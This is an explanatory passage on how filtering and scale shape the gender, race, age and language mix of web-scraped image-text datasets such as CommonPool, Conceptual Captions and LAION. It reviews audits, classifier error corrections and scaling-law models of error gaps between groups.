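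Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 pictures, of which about 11,000 had exactly one detected face. Rekognition labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female, and this surplus rose to 63.9% after filtering. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that about 29% of the faces labelled male and 25% of those labelled female passed.

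As a check, they compared each face's CLIP embedding with those of portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 subjects had stated their own race and gender. They assigned a gender only if the seven most similar portraits all agreed. Of the faces assigned a gender this way, 27.6% of the 3,070 male faces and 24.9% of the 2,444 female faces passed. The 2.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it supports the Rekognition result.

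Among people under 20, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often. Among people 20 and older, men were more common and passed more often, and older women were especially unlikely to pass. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already scarce.

Race does not fit the pattern. White faces made up 66.8% of the sample before filtering, but Black faces passed most often, followed by Latino, white and then Asian faces. The filter therefore lowered the Asian share of this sample and raised the Black share. That rise was mostly among Black men, 35% of whose pictures passed, compared with 29% of Black women's.

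These race results are less reliable than the gender ones. The method uses only four racial groups and has no category for Middle Eastern people. On held-out test portraits, it classified race correctly 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latina women. Ordinary web pictures are harder to classify than studio portraits. The method also relies on CLIP for both sorting and filtering, so the same error could affect both.

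Language had the largest effect that can be expressed as a change in share. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample of 100,000, and 48% of them passed the filter. The overall pass rate was 30%, so the rate for all other languages together must have been about 20%. This table gives the resulting shares.

| Group | Share before filter | Pass rate | Share after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female faces (Rekognition) | 41% | 25% | 38% |
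| Female faces (similar portraits) | 44% | 25% | 42% |
| English captions | 35.5% | 48% | about 57% |

After English, the highest pass rates were for Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages. Pass rates were also generally higher for websites with Western country endings, such as .uk, and for websites on servers in Western countries. Language explains part of this, because the differences between countries were smaller when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions. A website's server can also be far from the people in its pictures.

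Pass rates also varied by type of website. Stock-photo sites had the highest, 20 percentage points above the next category. A professional picture of a model posing as a bride, with a plain English caption, is close to ideal for this filter. The photographer in Lagos may not have written that kind of caption for a picture of a real bride.

Hong and colleagues are careful about why a group's pictures might pass the filter less often. CLIP might score that group badly, or the websites that show it might have worse alt-text. The group's share of the dataset falls in either case, but the remedy would be different.

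Hong and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to LAION. This is reasonable for English pairs, because LAION also filtered those with an OpenAI CLIP model, though a smaller one. It is less certain for LAION's other languages. Hong and colleagues criticise that part of LAION-5B as the product of a model trained on English text, but LAION used a multilingual CLIP and a lower threshold there, so the bias towards English may have been smaller than in CommonPool.

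### English-only against global training

Many developers go further and train only on pairs with English text. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by training SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP, on three versions of WebLI, a Google dataset of image-text pairs. The first had only English captions, the second had captions in every language, and the third had the second version's images with all captions machine-translated into English. Every model trained on 10 billion pairs, so the English-only models had as much training as the others. The scores below are averages over three models of each kind.

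| Test | English only | Global, original captions | Global, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household items) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the text for an image | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, finding the image for a text | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

The English-only models tended to mistake landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. In one case, a model identified Iran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Canada.

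On Dollar Street, global data helped most with pictures from poor households. The English-only models correctly classified 29.9% of pictures from homes living on up to $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Global training with translated captions narrowed the gap by 5.1 points, to 27.4.

Without translation, global data barely changed the overall Dollar Street score. This may be because the test used English category names, which suit a model trained on English captions. Pouget and colleagues therefore also tested the picture network alone. They trained a simple classifier on the network's output for up to 25 labelled pictures per country, then had it guess where other pictures came from. On GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects photographed around the world, accuracy rose from 23% with English-only training to 37% with global training,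 whether or not the captions were translated. The global models had evidently learned more about what different places look like.

In a test of concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages, global training with translation helped with Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili. None of these tests measured how well the models handled people's faces, and Pouget and colleagues treat cultural diversity as separate from social bias.

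They also tried to combine the advantages of both versions of the data. They trained some models on one version and then the other, and others on a mixture throughout. The next table compares some of the results with those from each version alone.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Global (translated) only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
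| English, then global for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Five parts English to one part global, mixed | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Equal parts, mixed | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Training on global data first and English data last matched the English-only score on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues rightly present this as an improvement without a sacrifice, but it kept only a little over a third of the gain on landmarks. An equal mixture of the two kept about 80% of that gain but lost 0.7 points on ImageNet. The first approach is more practical for a developer who already has a global model, because adding a short round of English training takes less than a tenth of the compute needed to train a new one.

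### Whether filtering involves a trade-off

There are good reasons to filter. A model learns nothing about brides from a picture of one with the alt-text "blank", but the picture takes as much computing to process as a well-described one. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular home pages, in which about 11% of images with alt-text had alt-text this uninformative. They also report that the best filtering method DataComp's organisers tried, judged by accuracy on a set of standard tests, included a CLIP filter. Software filtering is also cheap. LAION paid no crowd workers, yet a small model trained on LAION-400M reached 62.9% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's equivalent.

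Some developers did little filtering. Google trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs, on the theory that a large enough dataset makes up for bad captions. Birhane and colleagues call this "scale beats noise" and object to it. Scale helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not with consistent ones. If captions regularly describe women by their looks and men by their jobs, more captions will make the pattern clearer. Removing the CLIP filter would not produce a balanced dataset either, since the faces sampled from CommonPool were two-thirds white and mostly male before filtering.

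The argument for removing images of abuse is separate and much stronger. It does not depend on accuracy, and neither study gives evidence against it.

Training on global data appears to reduce accuracy partly because of the choice of tests. ImageNet appears to have few pictures from India, so a model that gets better at recognising Indian household goods will gain almost nothing on that test. Developers who choose their filters by ImageNet scores will tend to keep the data that suits ImageNet, and their results will not show the loss of accuracy for people in places that ImageNet covers poorly.

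But better tests would not remove the trade-off. On Dollar Street, which covers 63 countries, switching from English-only to translated global data raised accuracy for Africa and South America but lowered it for North America and Europe. Both models were tested on the same pictures and category names, so a Western bias in the test can't explain the loss. With a fixed amount of training, using more pictures from some regions leaves room for fewer from others. The results for the equal mixture suggest that the loss can be small, at least on ImageNet. It might be smaller still for larger models, since Pouget and colleagues tested only one fairly small size.

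This evidence is more about choosing data by language than about CLIP filters. Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison after using a similar filter, trained on global data, to remove about 60% of the pairs. The global models still did better on Dollar Street, landmarks and GeoDE, and worse on ImageNet and COCO. But both sides of the comparison used filtered data, so it can't isolate any loss caused by the filter itself. Google researchers later studied that question with WebLI-100B.

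A CLIP filter also doesn't have to favour English as strongly as the one used on CommonPool did. If DataComp had kept the best 30% of pairs within each language, English would have stayed at 35.5% of the captions instead of rising to about 57%. This would have required a model that could score the other languages properly, and LAION had already used one. Models trained on the dataset would probably have scored lower on ImageNet, but the dataset would have kept more pictures from places that ImageNet barely covers.

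## Counting the people in web-scale datasets, 2023–2026

The CommonPool study used about 11,000 pictures, each with one detected face, to measure how a filter changed groups' shares. Three audits published between 2023 and 2026 counted many more people in other web-scraped datasets. Crowd workers labelled the people in one audit, and software labelled them in the other two. All three audits found more men than women, and white people were by far the largest racial group. But the reported white share ranges from 28% to 62.5%, mostly because the researchers used different methods for handling people whose race was unclear.

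### 35,000 people in Conceptual Captions

Google's Conceptual Captions (2018) has about 3.3 million web images with captions made from their alt-text. Google removed pornography and replaced names with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had crowd workers label 35,347 people in 18,889 of these images.

A detector marked people who took up more than 5,000 pixels. The researchers then removed marked areas that showed nobody, several people or something other than a photograph. Three workers judged each person's age, gender, skin type and ethnicity. They saw only the part of the picture containing the person, so that the surroundings would not influence them. A label became final if at least two of the three chose it.

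The workers labelled 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women. The next table compares all their individual answers about ethnicity with the final labels.

| Group | Share of workers' answers | Share of people, final labels |
|---|---|---|
| White | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Black | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Latino | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Indian | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| East Asian | 3.7% | 2.7% |
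| Southeast Asian | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Unsure | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Other, or no majority | 0.2% | 12.6% |

Majority voting barely changed the Black share but cut the Middle Eastern share by about four fifths. If one worker labels a man Middle Eastern, another Latino and the third white, he gets no label. The tiny final shares for some groups therefore partly reflect disagreement among the workers. White people made up about 75% of those who got one of the seven group labels.

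One way to summarise this mix is the "effective number of species", another of the ecological measures that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues reviewed. If p is each group's share, then

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

A dataset split evenly among seven groups would score 7, and a dataset with only one group would score 1. Conceptual Captions scores about 2.5 based on its final labels, so it is roughly as varied as a dataset split evenly between two or three groups.

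Black women were especially scarce. Garcia and colleagues found 823 of them, compared with 13,651 white men. If gender and ethnicity had been independent, they would have found nearly 1,290.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced than COCO, an older collection of everyday scenes. The share of lighter-skinned people exceeded the share of darker-skinned people by 64 percentage points in Conceptual Captions and 53 in COCO. But about 31% of the people in COCO had no clear skin rating, against 5% in Conceptual Captions, which makes COCO's gap look smaller. Among people with clear ratings, 83.5% had lighter skin in Conceptual Captions and 88% in COCO. Men made up 64% in Conceptual Captions and 67% in COCO. On this measure COCO is slightly more skewed, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic collection made the imbalance worse.

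The detector's misses explain little of the skew toward lighter-skinned people. When Garcia and colleagues tested it on COCO, it found 49% of the darker-skinned people and 55% of the lighter-skinned ones. If it missed people at the same rates in Conceptual Captions, the true darker-skinned share of people with clear ratings would be about 18%, compared with the measured 16.5%.

### 200 million people in LAION-400M

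Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled people in a whole dataset instead of a sample. Their copy, downloaded in September 2022, had about 376 million of the dataset's image-text pairs. A detector drew boxes around about 277 million people. The researchers dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and human raters no longer agreed reliably about gender below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

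Girrbach and colleagues trained classifiers because there were too many boxes to label by hand. For gender, they had three vision-language models sort 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then trained a classifier on 100,000 of these, mostly boxes on which all three models agreed. It labelled 42% of the dataset's boxes as men and 35% as women, so men were about 55% of the people with a clear gender label.

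The race classifier was harder to train. The researchers searched the captions for country names and for words such as "Korean" or "Hispanic", and took a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models gave it the label that the caption suggested. The models did so for 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino one. The classifier therefore learned the Latino category only from the small minority of people whom all three models had labelled Latino.

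The classifier was right on 87% of its test images, but those images had passed the same check, so the test left out most people who are hard to classify. This probably explains why Latino and Middle Eastern people were among the groups it recognised best, even though human raters often disagree about them.

In the full dataset, the classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes white and more than half "unclear". The white share was roughly four times that of Black people, the next largest group. Results were similar for CC12M, a later Google dataset of 12 million captioned web images, though it had a somewhat higher share of white people and a lower share of other groups.

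Girrbach and colleagues also counted country names in the captions. Among pictures with at least one person, 603,457 captions mentioned the United States and 601,939 mentioned India. Captions are a poor guide to where most pictures come from, because Americans writing for other Americans have little reason to mention the country. The similar counts therefore don't show that the pictures are more evenly split than in Open Images, where located American pictures outnumbered Indian ones by 16 to one. Even equal numbers of pictures would underrepresent India relative to its population, which is about four times that of the United States.

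### 80,000 faces in LAION-5B

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues randomly sampled about a million web addresses from LAION-5B, half from the English part and half from the multilingual part. They used the version LAION released in 2024 after removing illegal images. Only 46% of the addresses yielded a usable picture. In those pictures they found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels, which they sorted with two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace.

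FairFace and DeepFace both labelled 50 to 60% of the faces white. FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of the faces male, compared with about 70% for DeepFace. FairFace also labelled more faces Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did.

The multilingual part was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part, and it was more male. This is surprising, since its captions are in more than 100 languages. The reason may be that few of those captions are in Chinese, or that stock photographs and pictures of celebrities circulate in many languages. The audit did not test either explanation.

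The researchers calculate a margin of error of about half a percentage point for the English part. This covers only random sampling error, which is much smaller than the disagreement between the classifiers over the same faces. It doesn't cover bias from missing pictures. If news sites keep their photographs online for longer than shops do, for instance, the surviving sample over-represents people who appear in the news.

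*Facial Demography Analysis of the LAION Dataset*, an earlier short paper by Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2025), reports the same main patterns for the English part. It appears to use the same roughly 37,000 English faces, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

### Why the white shares look so different

The white shares reported for LAION-400M (28%) and LAION-5B (50 to 60%) are fairly close when both are calculated only from people who were given a race label. The LAION-5B classifiers had to choose a race for every face, but the LAION-400M classifier could label a box "unclear", and more than half of the boxes got that label. At least 56% (28 ÷ 50) of the LAION-400M boxes that received a race label were therefore labeled white.

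| Dataset | Unit counted | White, of everyone counted | White, of those given a group | Male, of those given a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 35,347 people | 62.5% | 75% | 64% |
| LAION-400M | 199.9 million bodies | 28% | at least 56% | 55% |
| LAION-5B | 79,902 faces | 50–60% | 50–60% | 57–70% |

The 56% covers only the people the classifier could label. If everyone it labelled "unclear" were non-white, the white share of the whole dataset would be 28%, and if they were all white, it would be nearly 80%. Neither extreme is plausible. In tests, the classifier wrongly labelled white people "unclear" more often than people from other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the real white share is higher than they measured. But they also found that boxes with high scores for "Black" tended to have high scores for "unclear", so the classifier may have missed Black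 people too.

The two LAION audits also counted different things, one bodies and the other faces. A body box can contain someone seen from behind or someone whose face is only a few pixels wide, and the classifier may assign gender based on clothes. A face audit leaves these people out and gives more weight to portraits and close-ups. This could explain some of the difference in men's share, but the choice of classifier alone changes that share by about ten points. These figures are therefore not enough to tell whether men are more common among faces than among bodies.

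Conceptual Captions has the highest white share. Part of the difference may be real, since CC12M also had more white people than LAION-400M when the same software labelled both. Majority voting may also explain part of it, because it removed many people from the smaller groups.

### Correcting for classifier errors

A classifier that sometimes labels other people white will overstate the white share, and one that misses white people will understate it. Suppose it labels a fraction s of white faces white, and a fraction f of all other faces white. If w is the true white share, then

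observed share = s × w + f × (1 − w)

which rearranges to

w = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Kärkkäinen and Joo found that their classifier correctly labelled 93.7% of the white faces in FairFace's own test images, so s = 0.937. It correctly labelled 75.4% of the Black, Asian and Indian faces. It mislabelled the other 24.6%, but not always as white. It labelled some Indian faces Black, for example. Therefore f could be anywhere from 0 to 0.246.

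Suppose the classifier labels 55% of LAION-5B's faces white. With f = 0, the true share is 0.55 ÷ 0.937, or about 59%. With f = 0.246, it is (0.55 − 0.246) ÷ (0.937 − 0.246), or about 44%.

This correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on LAION's pictures as on the test images, which is doubtful. On tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests, Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier was still right for 92.8% of white faces but only 63.9% of other faces, including those of Latino and Middle Eastern people. The next table shows how much this matters, again starting from an observed share of 55%.

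| Source of error rates | No errors labelled white | Half labelled white | All labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace's test images | 59% | 52% | 44% |
| Tweets, news and protests | 59% | 49% | 33% |

There is some evidence that many misclassified faces do get labelled "white". Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, ran FairFace's classifier on 5,000 faces from each of its seven groups. Its average score for the label "white" was 76% on white faces, 42% on Indian faces, 31% on East Asian faces and 3% on Black faces. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the classifier did much worse in this test than in Kärkkäinen and Joo's, even though the faces came from FairFace's own dataset. The way Riccio and Oliver prepared the pictures may have reduced its accuracy.

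The large differences between groups also mean that f depends on which groups make up the non-white people in a dataset. It will be low if most are Black and much higher if most are Indian or East Asian, so a correction worked out for one dataset may be wrong for another.

Riccio and Oliver mainly studied Instagram's beauty filters, which raised the average "white" score for every group. Retouched photographs of models and celebrities might have a similar effect on counts of people in web images, though Riccio and Oliver did not test this.

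On this evidence, the true white share of LAION-5B's faces is more likely below 55% than above it, and half is a reasonable guess. Even the lowest figure in the table, 33%, is about twice the 16% that white people would have if all six groups were equal. DeepFace's similar result adds only a little confidence because the two classifiers may share biases, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge.

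### How far people agree about race

The correction also takes for granted that each face has a correct label. People often disagree about what that label should be. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To check their race classifier, Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images. The two labelers' agreement had a kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If they used the seven groups and "unclear" about equally often, they would have agreed on 12.5% of the images by chance, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that they chose the same label for about 70% of the images.

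The average kappa between the classifier and a person was 0.638, almost as high as between two people, so the classifier is roughly as good as another human rater. But when two people disagree, it can't show which of them is right, and a larger dataset or a better classifier would not remove the disagreement.

In Conceptual Captions, agreement between workers (kappa) was 0.89 for gender but only 0.41 for ethnicity. For skin type, it was 0.24 with six categories and 0.59 after Garcia and colleagues merged them into lighter and darker. Agreement on ethnicity might have been even lower with a more varied group, since 74% of the 84 workers were American and 86% had lighter skin.

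Raters disagree about some groups much more than others. Girrbach and colleagues' two raters often differed over who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. In a small labelling study, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that human labels were reliable for Asian, Black and white faces but not for Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Its raters labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern".

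Disagreement over labels limits the audits in different ways. In Conceptual Captions, white people would still be a majority, at 62.5%, even if everyone without an agreed label were non-white. The Middle Eastern share could reasonably be 1% or 5%. The LAION-5B audit merged East and Southeast Asian people into one category to get a more reliable figure, so it can't show whether Southeast Asians are missing.

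### Crime words and other associations in LAION-400M

Head counts do not show what kinds of pictures people appear in. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for 63 words related to crime, including "murderer", "fraud", "arrest" and "terrorist". They then compared the people in the matching images with those in the dataset as a whole, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels:

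change = (share among crime-word images ÷ share in the dataset) − 1

This is the representation ratio minus 1, with the dataset itself as the baseline.

| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so they do not mean that most people in the crime-word images are Middle Eastern. If a group accounted for 3% of the images overall, a 206% increase would raise its share to about 9%. If white people accounted for 60%, a 22% fall would leave them with 47%, probably still the largest share.

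A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean the person pictured is a criminal. The picture could show a police officer making an arrest, a victim, or an actor in a thriller. Some words on the list also have innocent meanings, as "battery" does in phone advertisements. Such cases would make the measure noisier, but they can't easily explain why the Middle Eastern share triples while the white share falls.

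The classifier is a more serious concern. It learned what "Middle Eastern" looks like partly from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria. Many of these may be news photographs of armed conflict. If the classifier learned to treat uniforms or rubble as signs of a Middle Eastern person, it would exaggerate the link with crime and terrorism. Repeating the count with only the faces visible would help test this.

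The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues scored it with VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative by its words. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. But software for detecting hate speech gave higher scores to captions for women than to captions for men, often because the captions for women were pornographic.

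To find other themes, the researchers had a vision-language model write a new description of each person. They then used software that finds recurring patterns in text to match the descriptions to a list of 2,392 topics. They ranked the topics by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often group i and topic t occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(i, t) = log [P(i, t) ÷ (P(i) × P(t))]

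The topics with the highest PMI for Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. For Black men they included basketball, American football and assault, and for Black women they included poverty and skin conditions. White women's topics included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, while white men's included men's health, ice hockey and ageing. Girrbach and colleagues see the more general topics for white people as a sign that the dataset treats them as the default.

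That interpretation is plausible, but the PMI formula also contributes. PMI cannot exceed −log P(i), where P(i) is the group's share of the people, so large groups have a lower maximum. A group that makes up 30% of the people can be at most 3.3 times as common under a topic as it is overall, because it cannot exceed 100% of the people there. A group that makes up 1% can be up to 100 times as common. Large groups will therefore tend to have weaker associations even if nobody treats them as the default. This does not explain why their topics are pregnancy or ageing in particular.

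Some of the topics are clearly mistakes. "Java (programming language)" ranked highly for Southeast Asians because of the Indonesian island, and "Curling" ranked second for Black women, perhaps because the descriptions mentioned curly hair. The list is more useful for suggesting patterns to check than for measuring how strong they are. In a separate analysis, Girrbach and colleagues found that how often social roles appear with each gender in the dataset is closely related to the gender bias of models trained on it.

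### Age, gender and emotion in LAION-5B

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used Ducher's Z to look for associations between groups and traits in LAION-5B. Z is 0 when a group and a trait occur together as often as chance would predict, 1 when they overlap as much as possible, and −1 when they overlap as little as possible.

These scores are easier to interpret as shares. Here p(g) is the group's overall share and p(y) is the trait's. Among people with the trait, the group's share is p(g) + Z × (1 − p(g)) if Z is positive and the trait is rarer than the group, and p(g) × (1 + Z) if Z is negative and p(g) + p(y) is less than 1. The table applies these formulas to the FairFace results, taking 59% of the faces as male and assuming that fewer than 41% are in their twenties.

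| Group and trait | Z | 95% confidence interval | Group's overall share | Share among people with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, angry | 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.43 | 59% | 76% |
| Women, aged 20–29 | 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.35 | 41% | 62% |
| Women, Middle Eastern | −0.32 | −0.34 to −0.30 | 41% | 28% |

Women are therefore a minority of the faces overall but a clear majority of those in their twenties. FairFace counted more women than expected below age 30 and more men than expected above it. With DeepFace, which tends to estimate higher ages, the change came at 40. ImageNet's person categories have a similar pattern, with a much smaller share of women in middle age than in youth. This is one of the best-supported findings about web images because it holds across three classifiers and two very different ways of collecting pictures. The exact size of the difference is less certain, because software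 may underestimate the age of women who wear make-up or appear in retouched photographs.

The results for race and gender together are weaker. Both classifiers found fewer Middle Eastern women than expected, but DeepFace found fewer Black women than expected while FairFace found slightly more than expected. Human raters found a clear shortage of Black women in Conceptual Captions and of darker-skinned women in COCO. These findings make DeepFace's result more believable, although they come from different datasets.

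Both classifiers also found fewer older Black people than expected. FairFace found relatively more white infants than infants of other races.

The narrow confidence intervals come from recalculating Z on 1,000 random resamples of the same faces. They show that the scores would change little with another sample, but they do not account for classifier errors. These errors matter most for emotion, where the classifier was right on only 66.4% of the test images in AffectNet. AffectNet's labels also link women with happiness and men with anger. If the classifier was trained on data with that pattern, it may label a man's neutral face as angry and a woman's as happy.

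Garcia and colleagues' crowd workers also labelled women as happy more often than men in Conceptual Captions, but the workers may hold the same stereotype. Their activity labels depend less on reading faces. They labelled 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men as taking part in sport. People often smile when they pose, so some of the link between women and happiness probably reflects the kinds of pictures people put online.

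## Why adding images raises counts but not always shares

LAION-5B is more than a thousand times the size of Conceptual Captions, yet men and white people were the largest groups in both. A dataset can grow that much and keep a similar mix of people if the added images show each group in roughly the same proportions as before.

Suppose software picks people at random from a source in which a group has share p. A dataset of N people then has about N × p members of the group. In 95% of such datasets, the group's share will be within this distance of p:

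1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

If each person added to a dataset independently has a 10% chance of belonging to a group, the group's share will fall within about 1.9 percentage points of 10% in 95% of samples of 1,000 people. That range narrows to 0.19 points for 100,000 people and 0.019 for 10 million. The group's count rises from about 100 to about a million, while its share tends to get closer to 10%. Growth makes the share more stable, but doesn't move it towards an equal share or the group's share of the world population.

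Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, drew random samples of 1% and 10% from WebLI-100B, Google's dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs. The rarest of the seven languages they list as having little data makes up 0.001% of the pairs. That is about 10,000 pairs in the 1% sample and a million in the full dataset, but the share is the same in both.

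Size can also create false confidence. Meng (2018) calls this the "Big Data Paradox" in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, and calculated that a slightly skewed survey of around two million voters would estimate Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote no better than a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The survey with about 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, and the one with about 2,700 was off by 14%. The difference in error came from how the surveys found people, and the larger sample could not make up for it.

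Larger datasets are rarely random extensions of smaller ones, since their builders use new crawls and new rules, but their contents can still be similar. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between how often concepts appear in four web datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. A correlation of 0.63 still allows for real differences. The concepts were also mostly things such as birds and foods, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

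### How growth can change the mix

A group's share changes when the new pictures come from a different mix or when a selection rule changes. The numbers in the table are invented and are in millions of pictures, each showing one person.

| Change | Group's pictures before | Group's pictures after |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100 million pictures from a source where the group's share is 30% | 40 of 400 (10%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
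| Loosen a filter, so that it keeps 60% of the group's pictures and 65% of others, up from 20% and 30% | 20 of 290 (7%) | 60 of 645 (9%) |
| Keep growing an evenly split dataset after the group's pictures run out | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Remove duplicates, when websites copy other people's pictures more often | 10 of 100 (10%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |

Adding languages or websites moves a group's share of the dataset towards its share in the new source. This helps only if the new source has a different mix of people, and the racial mix of LAION-5B's multilingual part was barely different.

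Loosening a filter moves the shares closer to those of the unfiltered pool. In CommonPool, keeping more pairs would lower the English share, which the CLIP filter raised. But loosening a filter cannot correct a skew in the pool itself.

Dataset builders who want a particular balance can run out of pictures of some groups, which is why FairFace has no categories for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. Removing duplicates can raise or lower a group's share, depending on whose pictures websites copy most.

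Developers can also raise a share by repeating pictures, without adding new ones. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues raised each of their seven rare languages to 1% of the training data. For the rarest, this meant showing the model that language's image-text pairs about 1,000 times as often.

### From counts to errors

A model's error usually falls along a curve known as a power law:

error = a × n^(−c) + floor

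Here n is the number of training examples, a sets the starting level, and c sets how fast the error falls. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag fit a separate curve to each group, using that group's count as n.

Suppose a dataset is 90% group A and 10% group B, and both groups have a = 1, c = 0.25 and no floor. B's error is then 9^0.25, or about 1.73, times A's at any dataset size. The absolute gap between their errors shrinks to 10^(−0.25), or about 56%, of its previous value each time the dataset grows tenfold.

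| People in dataset | A's error | B's error | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.3% | 17.8% | 7.5 | 1.73 |
| 100,000 | 5.8% | 10.0% | 4.2 | 1.73 |
| 1 million | 3.2% | 5.6% | 2.4 | 1.73 |
| 10 million | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1.3 | 1.73 |

The gap has fallen by more than 80%, but the model still fails members of B 1.73 times as often as members of the other group. The absolute gap gives the number of extra failures per hundred people, which matters for judging total harm, while the ratio compares the risks that members of the two groups face. Reporting accuracy instead of error hides the ratio almost completely, since 98.2% and 96.8% look nearly the same. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, warn that curves of overall performance can also hide poor results for particular groups.

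Now suppose that A has a floor of 2% and B a floor of 5%.

| People in dataset | A's error | B's error | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.3% | 22.8% | 10.5 | 1.86 |
| 100,000 | 7.8% | 15.0% | 7.2 | 1.93 |
| 1 million | 5.2% | 10.6% | 5.4 | 2.02 |
| 10 million | 3.8% | 8.2% | 4.3 | 2.13 |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 | 2.50 |

As the dataset grows, the absolute gap still narrows but never falls below 3 points, and the ratio gets worse. Making the dataset half A and half B would not remove that 3-point gap either.

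Even with unlimited data, a model's error can differ between groups, either because the model suits one group better or because the input is less informative about the outcome for one group. Chen and colleagues prove that in the second case, no model can close the gap without more information about each person or worse predictions for someone. For photographs, more information could mean better exposure or higher resolution. If cameras underexpose dark skin, adding a million more underexposed photographs may not help much.

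Chen and colleagues tested this on US census records, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Growing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40%, and curves fitted to the results suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The model also wrongly labelled 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, but only 3.3% of lower-earning women. That gap of about 8 points was already close to the one the curves predicted for unlimited data.

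These limits are extrapolations, and Chen and colleagues caution that floors are hard to estimate from datasets of practical size. Smaller groups don't always have higher error. When the team predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, though they were only 3.4% of patients and white patients were 70.8%.

### When one group's pictures help another

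The 90/10 example assumes that group B learns nothing from A's pictures, which is too pessimistic for most image models. Edges, lighting and the general layout of a face are much the same for everyone. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore use both the group's own count, n_g, and the total count, n. In slightly simplified notation,

error for group g ≈ s × n_g^(−c) + t × n^(−d) + floor

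The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone's. The group's share doesn't matter if s is zero, and other groups' examples don't help the model learn about that group if t is zero.

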